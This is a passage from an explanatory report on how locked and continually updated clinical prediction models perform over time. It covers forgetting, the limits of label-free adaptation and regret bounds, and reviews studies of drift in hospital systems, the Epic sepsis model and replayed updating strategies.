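where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Replay methods keep some of the old examples and mix them into the new training data.

| Training on the new patients | w₁ | w₂ | Output for old patients (correct: 1) | Output for new patients (correct: 0) |
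|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New patients only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a penalty, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With replay of old patients | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty leaves w₁ at λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, w₁ is 0.9, so the model keeps most of its old ability and learns little. With λ near 0, it learns the new task and forgets the old one. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity (the ability to learn something new). Larger networks have more spare parameters, so the trade-off is usually less severe than in this example. Elastic weight consolidation refines the penalty by applying it most heavily to changes in the parameters that mattered most to the old task. It would not help here, because the two weights matter equally to the old patients.

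Replay does better in the table, but a hospital must keep old patient records to use it, and it works only while the old answers remain correct. After concept drift, the model learns an outdated relation from the stored cases. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe the same dilemma for periodic retraining. A model refitted only on recent data can lose what it learned earlier, and one refitted on all the data may fail to follow a real change. They suggest running a hospital's past records through each retraining procedure before choosing one.

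*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes monitoring that checks for forgetting in a system the US Navy hopes to use to track aircraft on ships' decks. The monitoring tests the updated model on a stored set of old images, so it can detect forgetting only of what those images cover. In small experiments on progressively rotated images of handwritten digits, retraining kept the classifier useful when the rotation changed slowly but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. A learning system can therefore carry the risks of updating and still fail to keep up with changes in its data.

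Forgetting is a defect of particular learning methods and is not evidence that the environment never changes. Behdin and colleagues stress this distinction, and also describe the case in which a fixed policy is enough. A checkers program that has provably solved the game cannot improve its results by learning. Few medical or driving tasks are close to being solved in this way.

### What inputs alone cannot reveal

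Replay and penalties assume that the learner receives correct answers for the new data. Test-time adaptation works without those answers, which limits what it can achieve. Suppose a blood marker is high in half of the patients and low in the other half at each of two hospitals. In one hospital the patients with high values are ill, and in the other those with low values are ill. A program that sees only the markers receives the same data in both places, so it adapts in the same way and gives the same answers. Every answer that is right in one hospital is wrong in the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%, and in at least one hospital the program is wrong at least half the time. This is true of any method that sees only the markers.

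Real changes are rarely so complete, but a new laboratory threshold for infection similarly changes the correct answers without changing the blood values. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this "real drift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, notes that a monitor without the correct answers can check only for "virtual drift", which is change in the inputs.

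The theory of domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained in one setting performs in another, puts a number on the missing information. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a bound from 2010 by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, it is

new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ

Here d measures how easily a model of the same family could tell the old inputs from the new ones, and λ, which earlier stood for the strength of a penalty, is now the smallest combined error on the old and new inputs that any single model in the family could achieve. When a program that is perfect in the first hospital moves to the second, its old error is 0, and d is 0 because the inputs are identical. But λ is 1, since every model's errors in the two hospitals add up to 100%, so the bound allows the program to be wrong every time. If the relation were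 reversed for only 5% of patients, λ would be at most 0.05, and so would the new error. A developer who sees only the inputs cannot tell which situation applies, because estimating λ requires correct answers from the new setting. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) cites further work by Ben-David and colleagues showing that adaptation without those answers can be impossible even under strong assumptions.

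Some researchers have argued that drift can be detected without labels, meaning the correct answers. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) calls labels "superfluous" for detection, though largely unavoidable for retraining. Its method tracks where new inputs fall relative to the classifier's decision boundary, the line between cases it assigns to one class and cases it assigns to another. This can work well when a change in the correct answers comes with a change in the inputs, as it often does, but *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that such methods depend on the two happening together. An alarm from an input monitor is therefore useful, but the absence of one doesn't show that the model is still right. Test-time adaptation, which updates the model using unlabeled inputs, can miss the same changes, and in benchmark experiments it sometimes ends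 in collapse.

A moderate number of labelled new cases helps a great deal. According to the survey, a developer should stop mixing old records with new ones once the number of labelled new cases reaches V/A². V measures the flexibility of the model family and, for logistic regression, equals the number of inputs plus one. A is the total difference between the two settings, including λ. For a logistic regression with 19 inputs and A = 0.1, the threshold is 20/0.01, or 2,000 cases. Beyond that, old records make the guaranteed result worse. The threshold is a rough guide at best, because the formula comes from a worst-case bound and A is hard to measure.

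### What a regret bound guarantees

The theory of online learning with correct answers is built on a quantity called regret. Regret is the number of errors a learning system makes over some period, minus the number that the best fixed choice in hindsight would have made.

Suppose a hospital runs a locked model and an updated one side by side and must decide which to follow for each patient. A simple rule for making that choice can provide a guarantee.

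1. It gives both models a weight of 1.
2. For each patient it picks a model at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. When the outcome arrives, it multiplies the weight of any model that was wrong by a number slightly below 1.

With a suitable multiplier, the expected regret after n patients is at most √(n × ln 2 / 2). For 10,000 patients, the multiplier is about 0.977 and the bound is about 59 errors, or 0.6 per 100 patients. This bound holds however the patients change, whereas the 3/n bound fails as soon as they do. However, the regret bound limits only the gap between the hospital's errors and those of the better model. If both models fail in 30% of cases, a hospital that also fails in 30% has no regret.

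The limit applies to the whole period, so the rule can still do badly for long stretches within it. If the locked model makes 200 fewer errors over the first 5,000 patients, the rule ends up following the updated one for fewer than 1 patient in 100. If conditions then change and the updated model starts making 10 fewer errors per 100 patients, the rule will still follow the locked model more often until the updated one has made up all 200 errors, which takes another 2,000 patients.

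The limit also does not protect every group. Suppose the updated model makes 300 fewer errors among 9,800 patients and 60 more among 200 patients with a rare condition. The rule moves towards the updated model, which makes fewer errors overall, and the error rate for patients with the rare condition rises by almost 30 percentage points. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that many results in online learning show that an evolving model will beat the original on average over several years, but not that it will do so in every subgroup or at every moment.

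The guarantee is also weaker over short periods. After 100 patients, the limit for the two-model rule is about 6 errors, which is high for a model that normally fails once in 100 cases. The rule doesn't depend on how its two models work internally, but a program that keeps changing the parameters of one neural network needs a different proof. Feng and colleagues report that such proofs are particularly hard to find.

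A regret bound also counts errors as they appear in the records, where a warning that prevented harm can look like a false alarm, as with the sepsis alarm. Feng and colleagues observe that the more effective such a model is, the faster its performance will seem to decline. Withholding the predictions for a random group of patients would give an unbiased measure of performance, but whether a hospital may ethically do that is a separate question.

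### An illustrative comparison of net risk

Whether a particular model should stay locked depends on how fast conditions change and how often updates go wrong, so none of these results settles the question. The comparison below uses invented numbers to show how these two rates interact.

Let r be the model's failure rate at release and d the amount by which drift raises it each month. A model that stays frozen for L months has a failure rate of r on the first day and r + dL on the last, so its average is

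frozen: r + dL/2

Now suppose that the developer releases a refitted version every T months, and that each good release brings the rate back to r. With probability q a release is bad and adds b to the failure rate until staff notice and restore the previous version m months later, where m is no longer than T. The average becomes

updated: r + dT/2 + qb(m/T)

The last term is the loss from bad releases. In this example, r = 1%, L = 24 months, T = 3 months, q = 5% and b = 4 percentage points.

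| Drift per month | Frozen for 24 months | Updated, bad release withdrawn after 1 month | Updated, bad release withdrawn after 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 point | 2.2% | 1.22% | 1.35% |
| 0.01 point | 1.12% | 1.08% | 1.22% |

With fast drift, updating is much better than freezing, even if every bad release stays in use until the next one replaces it. With slow drift, updating is slightly better if staff withdraw a bad release within a month, and worse if they take three months. For these values of L, T, q and b, the two policies are equally good at a drift of about 0.006 points a month with quick withdrawal and 0.019 with slow withdrawal.

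The developer can also choose the interval between updates. The average for the updated model is lowest when T = √(2qbm/d). If a bad release lasts one month, that is 2 months for the fast drift and about 6 for the slow one. With slow drift and slow withdrawal, the best interval is about 11 months, which lowers the rate to 1.11%, practically the same as the frozen model's.

The hospital only partly controls m, because outcomes such as 30-day readmissions arrive slowly, and staff need some other sign of trouble to withdraw a bad release sooner. The chance q that a bad release passes its tests and reaches patients depends on the testing. A version that fails in 5% of all cases instead of 1% would almost never get through even 100 representative tests without a failure. The bad releases that do get through are more likely to fail where nobody tested, for instance in 40% of cases among a tenth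 of the patients, which also raises the overall failure rate by about 4 points.

The average also doesn't show how bad a single release could be. A 0.5% chance of a release that adds 40 points gives the same value of qb as a 5% chance of one that adds 4, but the 40-point release injures ten times as many people while it is in use. The formula leaves out deliberate attacks and feedback loops, and it assumes that drift is steady and that every good release repairs it completely. Sudden drift would harm a frozen model more than steady drift if it came early in the 24 months, and less if it came near the end.

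## Observations of models left unchanged in service

The rates of drift in that comparison were invented. Researchers can measure real drift only by following a locked model after its release, and few have done so. Davis and colleagues note that most studies of drift use research databases rather than the predictions that a working system made for real patients. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review of clinical prediction models, found few studies that tracked a model for more than a year.

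### Four hospital systems over two years

Kopanitsa followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Each had passed its tests before release. During the study nobody changed the systems' parameters, input definitions, or decision thresholds (the probabilities at which they prompt staff to act).

| System | What it predicts | Predictions made | Wait for the correct answer |
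|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1,240,000 | 1 to 3 days |
| B | Sepsis within 6 to 12 hours | 410,000 | 3 to 14 days |
| C | Diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | 96,000 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days of a CT or MR scan | 68,000 | 7 to 30 days |

Each measure below has three values, from the test before release, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

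| System | Calibration slope (ideal 1) | Calibration intercept (ideal 0) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.02 → −0.18 → −0.36 | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 |
| B | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.01 → −0.21 → −0.41 | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 |
| C | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | −0.01 → −0.09 → −0.17 | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 |
| D | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.00 → −0.08 → −0.19 | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 |

All four systems got worse on all three measures. In System A, AUROC barely changed in the first six months, while the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88, a change well outside the margin of error. System B followed almost the same course. In System D, by contrast, AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while the slope was still statistically indistinguishable from 1. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration consistently fails before ranking does, but that describes Systems A and B much better than System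 D.

A slope of 0.71 means that System A exaggerated the differences in risk between patients. The effect on a particular patient depends on how Kopanitsa calculated the intercept, which the paper does not specify. If the slope and intercept came from a single fit of the recalibration formula, patients rated at 50% had a real risk of about 41% and patients rated at 5% had a real risk of about 8%, so some patients in danger would have looked safer than they were. The more usual method fits the intercept with the slope held at 1. In that case the system's average prediction was too high, roughly 12% when about 9% of patients needed intensive care, and the main result would have been unnecessary alarms. A hospital would need to know which error it had, because the two call for opposite corrections to the threshold.

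### Why the decline is easy to miss

Kopanitsa calls the pattern in Systems A and B silent calibration failure, because the models still rank patients about as well as before while the number of patients who cross a fixed threshold drifts away from what doctors intended. Individual doctors are unlikely to notice, since a patient with a predicted risk of 50% either needs intensive care or does not, and it takes the outcomes of more than a hundred such patients to distinguish a real rate of 41% from one of 50%.

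Waiting for outcomes causes a separate delay. System D made roughly 2,800 to 3,800 predictions a month, each about the following 30 days. If the system had gone wrong on January 1, the hospital could not have finished checking January's predictions until early March. By then the system would have been faulty for about two months and made some 6,000 to 7,500 predictions.

Calibration fell much further in System A than in System D, and the decline went unnoticed even though outcomes arrived within three days. A monthly calibration check would have revealed the early decline within weeks. Many products come without such a check. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

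### Missing and late inputs

To look for causes, Kopanitsa compared each system's calibration slope from month to month with several things that might have changed. Missing inputs had the most consistent association with decline. When the share of missing inputs was one standard deviation higher, the slope was typically lower by 0.42 standard deviations in System A, 0.38 in System B, 0.24 in System C and 0.21 in System D. Late data was also associated with worse calibration in every system except C. Changes in patient demographics had associations of only 0.03 to 0.06, not distinguishable from zero in any system. The frequency of the outcome had a modest association with calibration in A and B.

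The inputs that went missing in Systems A and B were mostly time-sensitive: recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the system made its prediction, and notes that staff had not yet completed. Missing inputs like these could mislead a model. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test only when they are worried, so the model has learned to associate a missing result with low risk. If a new laboratory system then delivers results two hours later than before, very ill patients will also have missing results, and the model will underestimate their risk even though neither the patients nor the disease has changed.

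The statistical evidence for this explanation is limited. Four systems followed for up to 24 months give fewer than 100 monthly observations, and anything else that changed steadily over the same period could produce a similar association. Kopanitsa found that missing and late data tended to increase before performance fell, which makes the explanation more plausible, but describes the results as associations, not proof of cause. The measures of patient change were also fairly crude, so a hospital might show no population shift even if its patients became sicker in ways its records did not capture.

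Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan separated the effect of the data feed from the effect of time more directly in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They trained a model on hospital stays from 2013 to 2017 to predict infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. From July 2020 to June 2021 they ran it on live data from 26,864 stays without showing doctors the scores. They then ran the same model on records of the same stays from the hospital's research database, where data arrive later but with more processing.

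| Data given to the same model | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Research database, 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research database, 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed, 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

AUROC rose by 0.005 between the two years in the research database, so the model's ranking had not worsened with time. Switching from the database to the live feed for the same patients lowered AUROC by 0.016. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The Brier score, however, worsened mainly with time. That is weak evidence about safety, because the model's scores were never usable as probabilities. Fewer than 1% of patients caught the infection, and predicting a 0.6% risk for every patient in 2019–20 would have given a Brier score of about 0.006.

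This experiment is a reason for caution about the first fall in Kopanitsa's figures, between the test and the first six months. A model usually receives live data for the first time when it goes into service, so some of that fall may come from the switch. The later fall in System A, from 0.88 to 0.71, is better evidence that a locked model declined in service, because both figures come from live use.

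The Michigan experiment also suggests that correcting a model's input data could improve its performance while the model stays locked. When Ötles and colleagues replaced the live feed's record of patients' past medications with the database's version, AUROC for the first half of the year rose from 0.769 to 0.787. That gain was larger than the whole difference between the model's results in 2019–20 and its live results a year later. Repairing a live feed is harder than substituting records months afterwards, but Davis and colleagues report that correcting technical errors after a change in a hospital's information system can sometimes restore a model's performance.

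Retraining a model on data from a faulty feed could be counterproductive, because the new version would learn to rely on the fault and become wrong again once someone repaired the feed. If the change is permanent, as when a hospital adopts new forms for recording symptoms, the model may need refitting. It therefore helps to know early which kind of change has occurred. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme at Stanford Health Care that tracks runtime errors and changes in the surrounding computer systems separately from the accuracy of the predictions.

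### How much four systems can show

Kopanitsa is the only author of the study of Systems A to D, which all belong to one organisation. Kopanitsa does not name the products, and access to the data is restricted, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis. The paper also omits the calendar dates that readers would need to match the decline to an event such as the introduction of a new records system. Systems in the same organisation may share laboratories, software and documentation rules, and a change in any of these could have affected all four. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from four unconnected hospitals. Kopanitsa warns against treating the size of the decline as universal.

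The study excluded any system whose owners were retraining it or changed its threshold. This kept deliberate changes from obscuring the decline, but it also removed every adaptive model from the comparison. The results therefore show that four locked models got worse, but not whether updated versions would have done better, which researchers have mostly tested on historical records. The exclusion could also make the estimate of drift too low if hospitals retrain their worst models first, or too high if they retrain the models they look after best and leave the neglected ones locked.

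Kopanitsa did not measure harm to patients either. Successful warnings may also have made the systems look worse than they were, but this probably doesn't explain much of the decline in System A, where the share of patients who needed intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%.

Other locked models have held up better. Davis and colleagues followed LACE+, a model for predicting hospital readmission developed in Ontario, after Vanderbilt University Medical Center calibrated it to its own patients. They divided each month's readmissions by the number the model predicted. This ratio showed no trend for two and a half years from January 2018, but it may have begun to fall in the final year, up to March 2022. The hospital could have been preventing more readmissions, or the model could have started to overestimate risk, and the ratio does not show which. It can also hide errors that cancel out,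 such as risk estimates that are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the rest. Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model was similarly steady for the patients it originally served.

The 2025 review cites one study in which calibration slopes stayed stable for about three years, but overall it suggests that calibration commonly deteriorates within 12 to 36 months. Some locked models evidently remain stable for years while others decline within six months, and a hospital cannot tell in advance which kind it has.

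### A sepsis alert in spring 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic brought a much more abrupt change. The University of Michigan's hospital used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program from the medical-records company Epic Systems that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Its first version was a locked regression model. The hospital switched off the model's alerts in April 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts, because the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision. Many patients now had a fever caused by a virus. In this report's terms this was concept drift, although the mix of patients changed at the same time.

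Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. But alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients who triggered one rose from 9% to 21%. The cancellations explain some of the rise in this share, since they removed many healthier patients from the wards. But even if every patient who would have triggered an alert had remained, the share would have risen only to about 14%.

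Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the additional alerts were right. More than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the alerts may have identified real danger. Even accurate alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their response to them around bacterial sepsis. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found no such surge at two German hospitals when pandemic records were run through models trained on those hospitals' earlier patients.

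This failure was easy to notice. Nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them within three to four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient. If the pandemic had instead caused the model to miss cases, nurses would have had far less to complain about, and the model might have stayed in use. Periodic retraining would have helped little in those first weeks, when the hospital had few COVID-19 patients with known outcomes. The hospital could switch the alerts off quickly because nobody had to work out how to correct them, but doing so left it without the model's warnings.

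### A model that was poor from the start

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known example of a medical model that performed badly in ordinary use, but most of that evidence concerns how accurate it was, not whether it got worse over time. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than its developer had reported. It raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which sepsis developed.

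Epic had released the model only in 2018, and the test ended before the pandemic, so the model had had little time to go out of date. More likely, it did not transfer well to patients and records unlike those it was developed on. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was imprecise. The model that the hospital switched off in 2020 had therefore already been weak there before the pandemic.

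Results from different hospitals support this reading. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that earlier outside tests of the Epic sepsis model gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. For *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the old version in the background at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a much wider gap than the decline over time in any of Kopanitsa's systems.

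Monitoring for drift would not reveal this kind of problem, because a model that performs poorly from its first day may never get worse. To find it, a hospital would have to test the model on its own patients before using it. If the model did badly, the hospital could fit a version to its own records and lock that version.

Four health systems each tuned the second version of Epic's sepsis model on historical records of their own patients before use. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The improvement can't be credited to local tuning alone, because Epic also changed the type of model and addressed other faults. One suspected weakness of the first version was that its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. Even the tuned version needed a different alarm threshold at each site. To catch 60%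 of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37.

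## Tests on historical records: updating compared with never updating

Kopanitsa had no updated versions of the four hospital systems to compare with the locked ones. Dated records make that comparison possible without risk to patients. A researcher fits a model to the records up to some past date and uses it to predict the outcomes of the patients who came next. Because those outcomes are already recorded, the researcher can score the predictions, update the model, move the date forward and repeat. Running the whole process with different updating rules, including never updating, shows how well each rule would have worked on the same patients.

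Replaying historical records tests an updating rule rather than a single model. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) propose that if a model changes with every patient, researchers should judge it by its running record of predictions, each made before the model learns that patient's outcome.

### How often models get worse with age

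In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four types of model (linear regression, two methods that combine many decision trees, and a neural network) on each of 32 datasets, making 128 pairs of model and dataset. The datasets came from four fields: the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports, and the prices of 11 stocks. In 20,000 simulated releases, they trained a model on the year before a random date and tested it at a random age. They then divided the model's mean squared error at that age by its error when new.

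The models got worse with age in 91% of the pairs, but in different ways. In some, the error grew gradually and occasionally shrank again. Others failed suddenly. On the weather data, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then broke down, while linear regression stayed accurate for several years. In a third group, the typical error changed little but the gap between good and bad cases widened, which a monitor of average error could miss. Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons. A weather model trained on three months of data had higher peaks of error than one trained on a full year.

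The 91% figure includes any worsening, however small, so it does not mean that nine models in ten become unsafe or need replacing by a certain age. It also depends on the mix of data, since 26 of the 32 datasets were about flights or stocks. But Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes, which are likely to harm a locked model most.

Two models can age very differently on the same records, so the choice of model affects how long a developer can safely leave it locked. Vela and colleagues conclude from this difference that the causes of ageing lie in the models, not in the data, but the data still have to change for a model to fail. Methods based on decision trees typically predict averages of past answers, so they cannot forecast a share price far above any in their training year. A steady rise in prices may therefore ruin a tree-based model while doing little harm to a linear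 one.

Each simulated release began with a fresh fit, so the results suggest how much accuracy a refit might recover. They do not show whether a long series of refits would recover it reliably. Testing that requires replaying the updates.

### Predictions that drift too high

Long medical records suggest that models' risk estimates need correcting more often than their ranking of patients. Davis, Lasko and others built several models to predict hospital-acquired kidney injury, using patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, and tested them on patients up to 2012. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed near 0.75, but every type of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, increasingly overestimated the risk. The frequency of the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while the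 patients became older and more of them had diabetes or cancer. A model that associated these traits with higher risk would therefore have raised its estimates while the real risk was falling.

The same paper describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, EuroSCORE predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. If an inspector had judged hospitals against these predictions in 2011, a hospital with twice the national death rate would still have looked better than expected.

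Errors of this kind are the ones that recalibration can correct, so the question is whether a full refit does any better.

### One new number or fifteen

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested both remedies on a logistic regression that predicts whether a patient will die within a year of a lung transplant. In the United States, such predictions are part of the score that helps decide who receives donor lungs, and that score had been updated only twice since 2005. They fitted the model to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died. They then ran it on the records of 10,948 transplants from 2010 to 2015, updating it every quarter. In this later group, 13.2% died.

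| Updating rule | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC | Calibration slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| Recalibrate the intercept, newest quarter | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope, newest quarter | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 |
| Refit, newest quarter | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 |
| Refit, newest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.761 |

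Recalibrating the intercept removed much of the overprediction. It also improved the Brier score by a small amount, which was enough to make the model slightly better than predicting 13.2% for every patient, which would have scored 0.115. The locked model was worse than that baseline, though nobody could have known the 13.2% figure in advance. No updating rule made the model good at ranking patients.

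Refitting on the newest quarter made the ranking worse and left the predicted risks almost unrelated to the real ones (calibration slope 0.021). The fitted calibration formula gives a death rate of about 13% for patients rated at 5% risk and about 14% for those rated at 50%.

The quarterly samples were too small to refit all 15 parameters. An average quarter had 456 transplants and about 60 deaths, or four deaths per parameter. If only the intercept were re-estimated, chance would typically shift it by about 0.14 on the log-odds scale, well below the correction of roughly 0.35 that the falling death rate required. But if 2% of patients, or about nine a quarter, had a particular warning sign, chance would typically shift the weight for that sign by about 1, which would multiply or divide those patients' predicted odds of dying by 2.7.

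One of the model's inputs was a rise of at least 150% in creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. In seven of the 24 quarters no patient had such a rise, so those quarters gave no information about the input's weight. A quarter with only a few such patients could be even more misleading. If two patients had the rise and both survived, ordinary logistic regression would make the weight as negative as the software allowed, and the model would predict almost no risk for the next patient with failing kidneys.

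Adding the seven previous quarters brought the number of deaths to roughly 480 and recovered most of the lost performance. Even so, refitting on all eight quarters did no better than recalibrating the intercept and slope on the same data, which gave an AUROC of 0.607 and a slope of 0.917. Including older data can also make a model less current. Jenkins and colleagues note that if an outcome changes steadily over the fitting period, the model matches the middle of that period. A model fitted to two years of transplants would thus be about a year out of date when released.

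Schnellinger and colleagues also tried a rule that used statistical tests each quarter to choose between keeping, recalibrating and refitting the model. With one quarter of data, the rule chose a refit five times and the calibration slope was 0.118. With two quarters, it never chose a refit and the slope was 0.766. Such tests compare candidates by how well they fit the patients used to update them, and a model with 15 free parameters can fit 60 deaths closely by chance. Testing each refit on patients held out of the update would have been a better safeguard. The replay shows the danger of refitting without this check, because it put every new version straight into use.

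### How many known outcomes an update needs

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, varied the number of known outcomes directly. They built a score that uses 14 answers from a national survey of American high-school students, on subjects such as bullying, sleep and alcohol, to estimate whether a student has attempted suicide in the past year. They locked the 2015 version and applied it to the 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated risk in three of the four surveys. The overestimate was largest in 2017, when the actual number of attempts was about 82% of the number predicted.

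For each later survey, Ma and colleagues then updated the score with between 250 and 4,000 answers, repeating this 50 times with different samples. With 250 answers, which included only 19 to 27 attempts, refitting lowered AUROC by about 0.04. Recalibrating the intercept gave a better Brier score and a better AUROC than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 answers, it still gave a better Brier score in at least 98% of repetitions. Recalibration also needed a fair amount of data. They called a score well calibrated if its intercept was within 0.10 of zero and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. Recalibration met this standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 answers, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000.

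In 2021 the locked score was already well calibrated, and updating it on small samples only made its probabilities less stable. Newer models were not always better either, since only one of three models fitted to the immediately preceding survey was well calibrated in the next. A simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* gave a similar result. The updated models were worse calibrated than the locked one while the frequency of the outcome stayed constant, but once the frequency began to change, the locked model's calibration intercept moved steadily further from zero.

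The survey results are limited evidence of drift. The share of sampled students who took part fell from 60% in 2015 to 35% in 2023, so some of the change in the results may reflect who answered. The score also classifies what students reported about the past year and does not predict future attempts. Ma and colleagues also cite an example of stability in medical records, a study by Simon and others of about 13.1 million later visits. In that study, a suicide-risk model kept its ranking accuracy and calibration, and redeveloping it every year brought no consistent advantage.

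Refitting does better where data are plentiful or the original model had deeper faults. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a single update of a model that predicts how certain early pregnancies will turn out. The Brier score fell from 0.172 to 0.165 after recalibrating the intercept, to 0.158 after also correcting the slopes, and to 0.157 after a refit. Most of the gain again came from the simple corrections, but the refit did no harm. Outside medicine, *How do I update my model?* compares update strategies for models that forecast how business processes will unfold. Models that were never updated tended to be significantly less accurate, and full retraining was almost always the most accurate option or close to it. Updating the existing model with the new data was about as accurate as full retraining and took far less computing time.

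### Waiting for the outcome

In the lung-transplant replay, Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model each quarter with the one-year outcomes of the previous quarter's patients, which no hospital could have known yet. For someone who received a transplant in March 2010, that outcome was not known until March 2011, yet it affected predictions for patients in April 2010. The comparison between recalibration and refitting is still informative, because every updating rule had the same advantage. But the measured benefit of updating over never updating is probably too large.

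In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), Levy, Coppa and colleagues criticised the lung-transplant study on this point and built the delay into their own replay. They predicted whether patients admitted with COVID-19 to Northwell Health hospitals in the New York area would survive for 28 days. They developed the original model on data from 7,346 patients admitted by April 23, 2020. The replay covered 25,677 later patients, up to April 2022.

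1. After every 500 patients, the program checked the model on the most recent 2,000.
2. It measured the average gap between the predicted and observed probability of survival.
3. If the gap was more than 3 percentage points, it updated the model using those 2,000 patients.
4. It applied the new version only to patients admitted after the 28 days needed to learn the outcomes.

| Updating rule | Average calibration gap | AUROC |
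|---|---|---|
| Never update | 11.9 points | 0.758 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 2.1 points | 0.753 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 1.6 points | 0.755 |
| Refit with the same inputs | 1.4 points | 0.749 |

The locked model still ranked patients well by risk but became poorly calibrated, and recalibration fixed nearly all of this. When Levy and colleagues weighed correctly flagged deaths against false alarms, relying on the locked model would have been worse than ignoring it over a wide range of cut-offs, while the updated versions were generally useful. Refitting did not harm calibration here, probably because 2,000 patients included about 220 deaths on average and the model had only six inputs.

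When Levy and colleagues let the program use outcomes immediately, as Schnellinger and colleagues had done, the results were too optimistic. Their main replay also used some hindsight, because they chose the window size and updating threshold partly by rerunning the replay up to November 2021. The locked model was at an unusual disadvantage, because it learned from the first weeks of the pandemic and survival then rose from 77% to 89%. That 12-point rise is about as large as the model's whole calibration gap. Few developers would expect a model fitted to the first weeks of a new disease to stay accurate for two years.

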